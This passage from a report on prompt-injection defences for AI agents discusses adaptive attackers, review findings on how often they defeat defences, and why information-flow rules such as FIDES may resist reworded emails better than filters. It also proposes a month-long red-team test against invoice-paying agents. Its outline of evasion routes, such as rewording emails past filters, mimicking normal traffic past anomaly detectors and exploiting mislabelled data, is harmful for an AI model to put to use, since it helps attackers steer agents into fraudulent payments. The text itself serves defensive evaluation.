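An adaptive attacker learns how a defence works and changes the attack until it succeeds. Defences tend to do much worse against such attackers than against a fixed set of attacks. According to Paul and Nandy, Maloyan and Namiot's 2026 review of 78 studies found that adaptive attackers succeeded more than 85% of the time against state-of-the-art defences. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhan, Fang and colleagues in which adaptive attacks broke defences against indirect prompt injection. They also cite a large public competition, reported in March 2026, in which attackers had some success against every frontier model tested. They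 therefore warn against treating GPT-5.5's 0% on their own benchmark as evidence of immunity.

An adaptive attacker can reword an email until a filter accepts it, or copy the normal pattern of messages to avoid an anomaly detector. Rewording doesn't help against rules like those in FIDES, because the rules don't depend on the wording. The attacker has to find data with the wrong label, a harmful action that the rules permit, or a choice in an existing plan that they can exploit. This is a good reason to expect information-flow control to hold up better than filtering, but it remains an expectation, because FIDES and multi-CaMeL achieved their zero attack success rates against benchmark attacks that nobody had adapted to them.

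Hossain and colleagues warn that published results may exaggerate how well defences work, because studies with positive findings are more likely to appear in print. They scored the papers in their review on four aspects of quality, and real-world applicability scored lowest, averaging 2.9 out of 5.

The purchasing company could run a more demanding test itself by giving an outside team a full description of its rules and labels and letting the team send unlimited emails for a month. The company would use a test account instead of real money, and count how many fraudulent payments went through and how many genuine invoices its agents still paid on time.
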